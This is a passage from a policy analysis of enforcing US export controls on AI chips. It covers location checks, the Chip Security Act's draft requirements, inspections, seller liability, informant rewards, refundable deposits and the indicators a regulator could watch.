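The radio link is meant to make the distance check more precise. A verifier has to set the time limit above the slowest legitimate reply, and each extra millisecond allowed adds about 100 km to the distance limit. In simulations of ordinary 5G, the time limit had to be 39 milliseconds above the fastest reply, which made the check uncertain by about 3,900 km. On a 5G service designed for short delays, the allowance fell to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 km.

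Leases fix a fault in an earlier design that used power lines, where a chip permanently erased its own key if it failed a check. Any time limit tight enough to be useful rejects some valid replies. If it rejects one in a thousand and the regulator checks every hour, a compliant chip would erase its key after about six weeks on average. Under a lease, the same chip loses at most one lease period of use. The system raises an alarm only when a chip fails at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks, which should happen to a compliant chip in about one in a million runs of 1,000 checks.

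All of these results come from simulations with one device in an otherwise empty cell, and Rajaraman and colleagues specified some parts of the system without simulating them. The system could protect only future chips, since nobody can add a radio inside an H200. Buyers may also hesitate to build a business on hardware that a foreign regulator can switch off.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress seems likely to require simpler checks first. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). In December, congressional leaders added it to the annual defence bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on the 8th. The Business Times reported the next day that Congress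 was on track to pass the package within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The package was not yet law as of 9 December 2026. It also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

The defence bill has "taken language" from the Chip Security Act, in the words of Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026), so details may differ from earlier drafts. The fullest recent draft is the one that Huizenga offered to the House in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). It would require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre chips that anyone exports or transfers abroad, and the Commerce Department could choose among four kinds:

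- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that Commerce trusts, that it can account for every chip and has kept secure control of them
- location checks using timed messages from a landmark server
- any other mechanism that Commerce finds can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chips

U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an earlier version, defined a mechanism in general terms without naming audits or written statements. Naming them makes the law much easier to comply with, because a large American cloud company could satisfy it with paperwork. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A sensible regulation would reserve written statements for low-risk owners and use timed checks or audits for new data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

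The table shows the deadlines in the June draft if the president signs the bill at the end of 2026.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it recommends | Late July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | Late September 2027 |
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | End of 2027 |
| Commerce reports on possible improvements | End of 2028 |
| Commerce may require those improvements | Up to two years after its assessment |

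The draft does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, limits on where a chip will work, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. A system like the one in *5G CATS* would need both a switch and new hardware, so it is well outside what Congress had in mind. After giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis, Commerce could also waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage to foreign ones.

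Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version sets deadlines that are too long and requires only "periodic" audits instead of random ones, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. The alleged replica servers suggest that the audit problem is serious. But the word "periodic" doesn't stop Commerce from making unannounced visits, so the agency could fix this by regulation.

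The draft's coverage is a bigger limit. It leaves out chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as the gaming processors that Chinese companies have been modifying for AI work. It also can't reach chips that are already in China. And the draft says only that the regulation "may include" a requirement to tell BIS when a check fails. Without that requirement, Nvidia might know that a thousand chips had stopped responding without BIS finding out.

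### Inspections, resale records and seller liability

Physical inspections are slow, but they need no new technology and can be effective even when they check only a few chips. Suppose a data centre should have 2,000 chips but a quarter are missing. An inspector who asks to see 20 chips picked at random from the inventory has a 99.7 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent are missing, the chance is 18 percent. Inspections are therefore good at catching front companies that divert much of what they buy, but poor at catching small thefts. The inspector has to choose the chips and confirm that they are genuine, ideally by having each one sign a message, because counting boxes is weak evidence that the chips are there.

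Resale reporting is even cheaper. Each owner would tell BIS when it sold or scrapped a chip, much as car owners report a sale, and would remain responsible for the chip until it reported doing so. The June draft would let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and user and demand the information from anyone involved in its sale. The Congressional Budget Office expects companies to have that information readily available. Smugglers won't report their own sales, but when a chip turns up in China, investigators can start with its last recorded owner instead of tracing it from the factory.

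Fining sellers for diversion would give them a reason to use knowledge about their customers that BIS lacks. If buyers divert 4 percent of a distributor's chips and investigators discover half of those, a $100,000 penalty for each discovered chip costs the distributor an average of $2,000 per chip sold. The distributor would then be willing to spend up to that much per chip on checking its customers. The liability rule matters as much as the size of the penalty, because a seller that is liable only for diversion it knew about has a reason not to look closely. Huang's defence of Nvidia's record, that it never sold to a customer it thought was diverting chips, depends on what the company thought.

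Strict liability, which applies whether or not the seller knew, removes that temptation. It can also make sellers refuse any customer that looks risky, as some did after the remote-access rule, and so shut out honest small companies. Liability works best on sellers that deal directly with the final buyer and have enough money to pay. Small resellers often know their customers well but can close down before they are penalized, while Nvidia can pay but may be several sales away from the diversion. A compromise is to presume that the seller is liable unless it shows that it made specified checks.

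### Rewards for informants

Smuggling thousands of chips takes buyers, warehouse workers, freight agents and accountants, any of whom could report it. If five people know about a scheme and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent, above the 15 percent needed to deter smuggling under a total ban. With ten people, it is 40 percent. Small schemes that involve only relatives or close friends would be much harder to detect through such reports.

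A reward can raise each person's 5 percent chance of informing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. In the model, smuggling 1,000 chips under a ban earns the whole group a profit of up to $22 million. The penalty would be $100 million, so a 10 percent reward would be $10 million, far more than the $50,000 a warehouse manager might expect for keeping quiet.

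The government pays informants only when a tip succeeds, so rewards are one of the cheapest ways to find more smuggling. But a reward set as a share of the penalty is worth nothing if the smuggler's money is in China and the court never collects the penalty. A fixed minimum reward for each recovered chip would solve this, at some cost to the budget. Informants in Malaysia or Singapore would also need protection from their employers, and the US government can't guarantee that protection.

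### Refundable deposits

The buyer would pay a deposit with the purchase and get it back after showing, say three years later, that the chip was still where it was supposed to be or had been scrapped. The government would already hold this money, whereas it would have to collect a fine from someone who may have disappeared.

Suppose that a buyer could gain $22,000 by reselling a chip into the restricted market, with a 50 percent chance that the government would discover it. The deposit has to be large enough that the expected loss is at least equal to the gain:

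deposit = gain ÷ chance of discovery = $22,000 ÷ 0.5 = $44,000

| Gain from reselling | Chance of discovery | Smallest deposit that deters |
|---|---|---|
| $22,000 | 50% | $44,000 |
| $22,000 | 90% | $24,400 |
| $11,000 | 50% | $22,000 |
| $4,000 | 50% | $8,000 |

At 8 percent interest, tying up a $44,000 deposit for three years would cost the buyer of a $20,000 chip about $10,600, raising the cost of a lawful chip by about half. If the government required this deposit from licensed buyers in the restricted country, it would act like a fee. In the model with unlimited licences, any fee above $4,000 causes smuggling, so a badly designed deposit could cause the smuggling it was meant to prevent.

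Paying interest on the deposit would remove most of that cost, as would accepting a guarantee from an insurer. The insurer would then have its own reason to find out who the buyer was. Requiring the buyer to prove that it still has the chip, rather than relying on an investigator to prove that it doesn't, would help even more. The chance of discovery could then approach 100 percent, and the deposit could fall towards $22,000.

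Honest owners could lose their deposits, because a chip can fail a check after a breakdown or a fire. If 2 percent of them lost a $44,000 deposit, the average cost would be $880 a chip. The government would need to accept other evidence that a chip wasn't diverted, such as the broken chip itself. Given these costs, deposits make most sense for new companies placing large orders in countries where diversion is common. A front company founded three months ago may have nothing at stake except its deposit, while an established cloud company has a reputation and other assets to lose.

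### Whether fees should pay for enforcement

The fee could easily cover all this. One percent of the $955 million in duty that Customs had assessed by early November 2026 would pay for 40 BIS employees, based on the Congressional Budget Office's cost per employee. That is four times as many as the office expects the Chip Security Act to need.

BIS gets the money only if Congress appropriates it. Tying the agency's budget directly to the fee would be a mistake. Fee revenue stops when lawful sales stop, as Nvidia's did in November, which is also when buyers have the most reason to turn to smugglers. BIS would then be laying off investigators just as it needed them. Relying on fees would also give the agency a financial reason to approve licences.

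A fixed budget avoids both problems. Congress could base it on the number of chips abroad that BIS has to monitor and treat the fee as general revenue. If Congress wanted voters to see a link between the fee and the budget, it could pay the fees into a reserve and release the same sum each year, regardless of sales.

### What a regulator should watch

A regulator needs more than one figure to judge whether the regime is working. Every month it could collect the price premium on each type of chip, the share of approved licences that sellers have used, the mismatches between countries' trade records, and the number of failed location checks. The price premiums and the share of licences used are most informative when read together.

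| Pattern | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| High premium, licences nearly all used | Too few licences for the demand, so a lower fee would do little to reduce smuggling |
| Premium well above the fee, licences unused | Something other than the fee is blocking lawful sales, such as import approval or a shortage of chips |
| Premium below the fee, licences unused | The fee is too high, or buyers don't want that chip |
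| Premium falling, trade mismatch growing | Smugglers have probably found a cheaper route |
| Premium rising, trade mismatch shrinking | Enforcement may be working on that route, or smugglers may have moved to another |

The regulator has to measure the premium on the same chip that it licenses, after subtracting ordinary taxes. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold perhaps 10 to 14 percent of the H200s that BIS had approved by May, probably because Beijing was limiting imports. The few known H200 prices are too close to the lawful price including taxes to show whether the fee also deterred buyers.

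Interpreting failed location checks requires knowing the usual failure rate. Failures scattered across many sites probably mean faulty equipment or a time limit that is too tight. A cluster at one data centre, or among chips that one distributor sold, calls for an unannounced visit. If failures rise just after the premium on smuggled chips does, more owners may be reselling their chips. An absence of failures could mean that nobody is diverting chips, or that smugglers have switched to chips the system doesn't cover.

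BIS could test the checks by buying some chips, moving them without telling the people who run the system, and recording how many the system detected and how quickly. This would give BIS a measured detection rate for one kind of diversion, instead of the assumed rates that every estimate so far has had to use.
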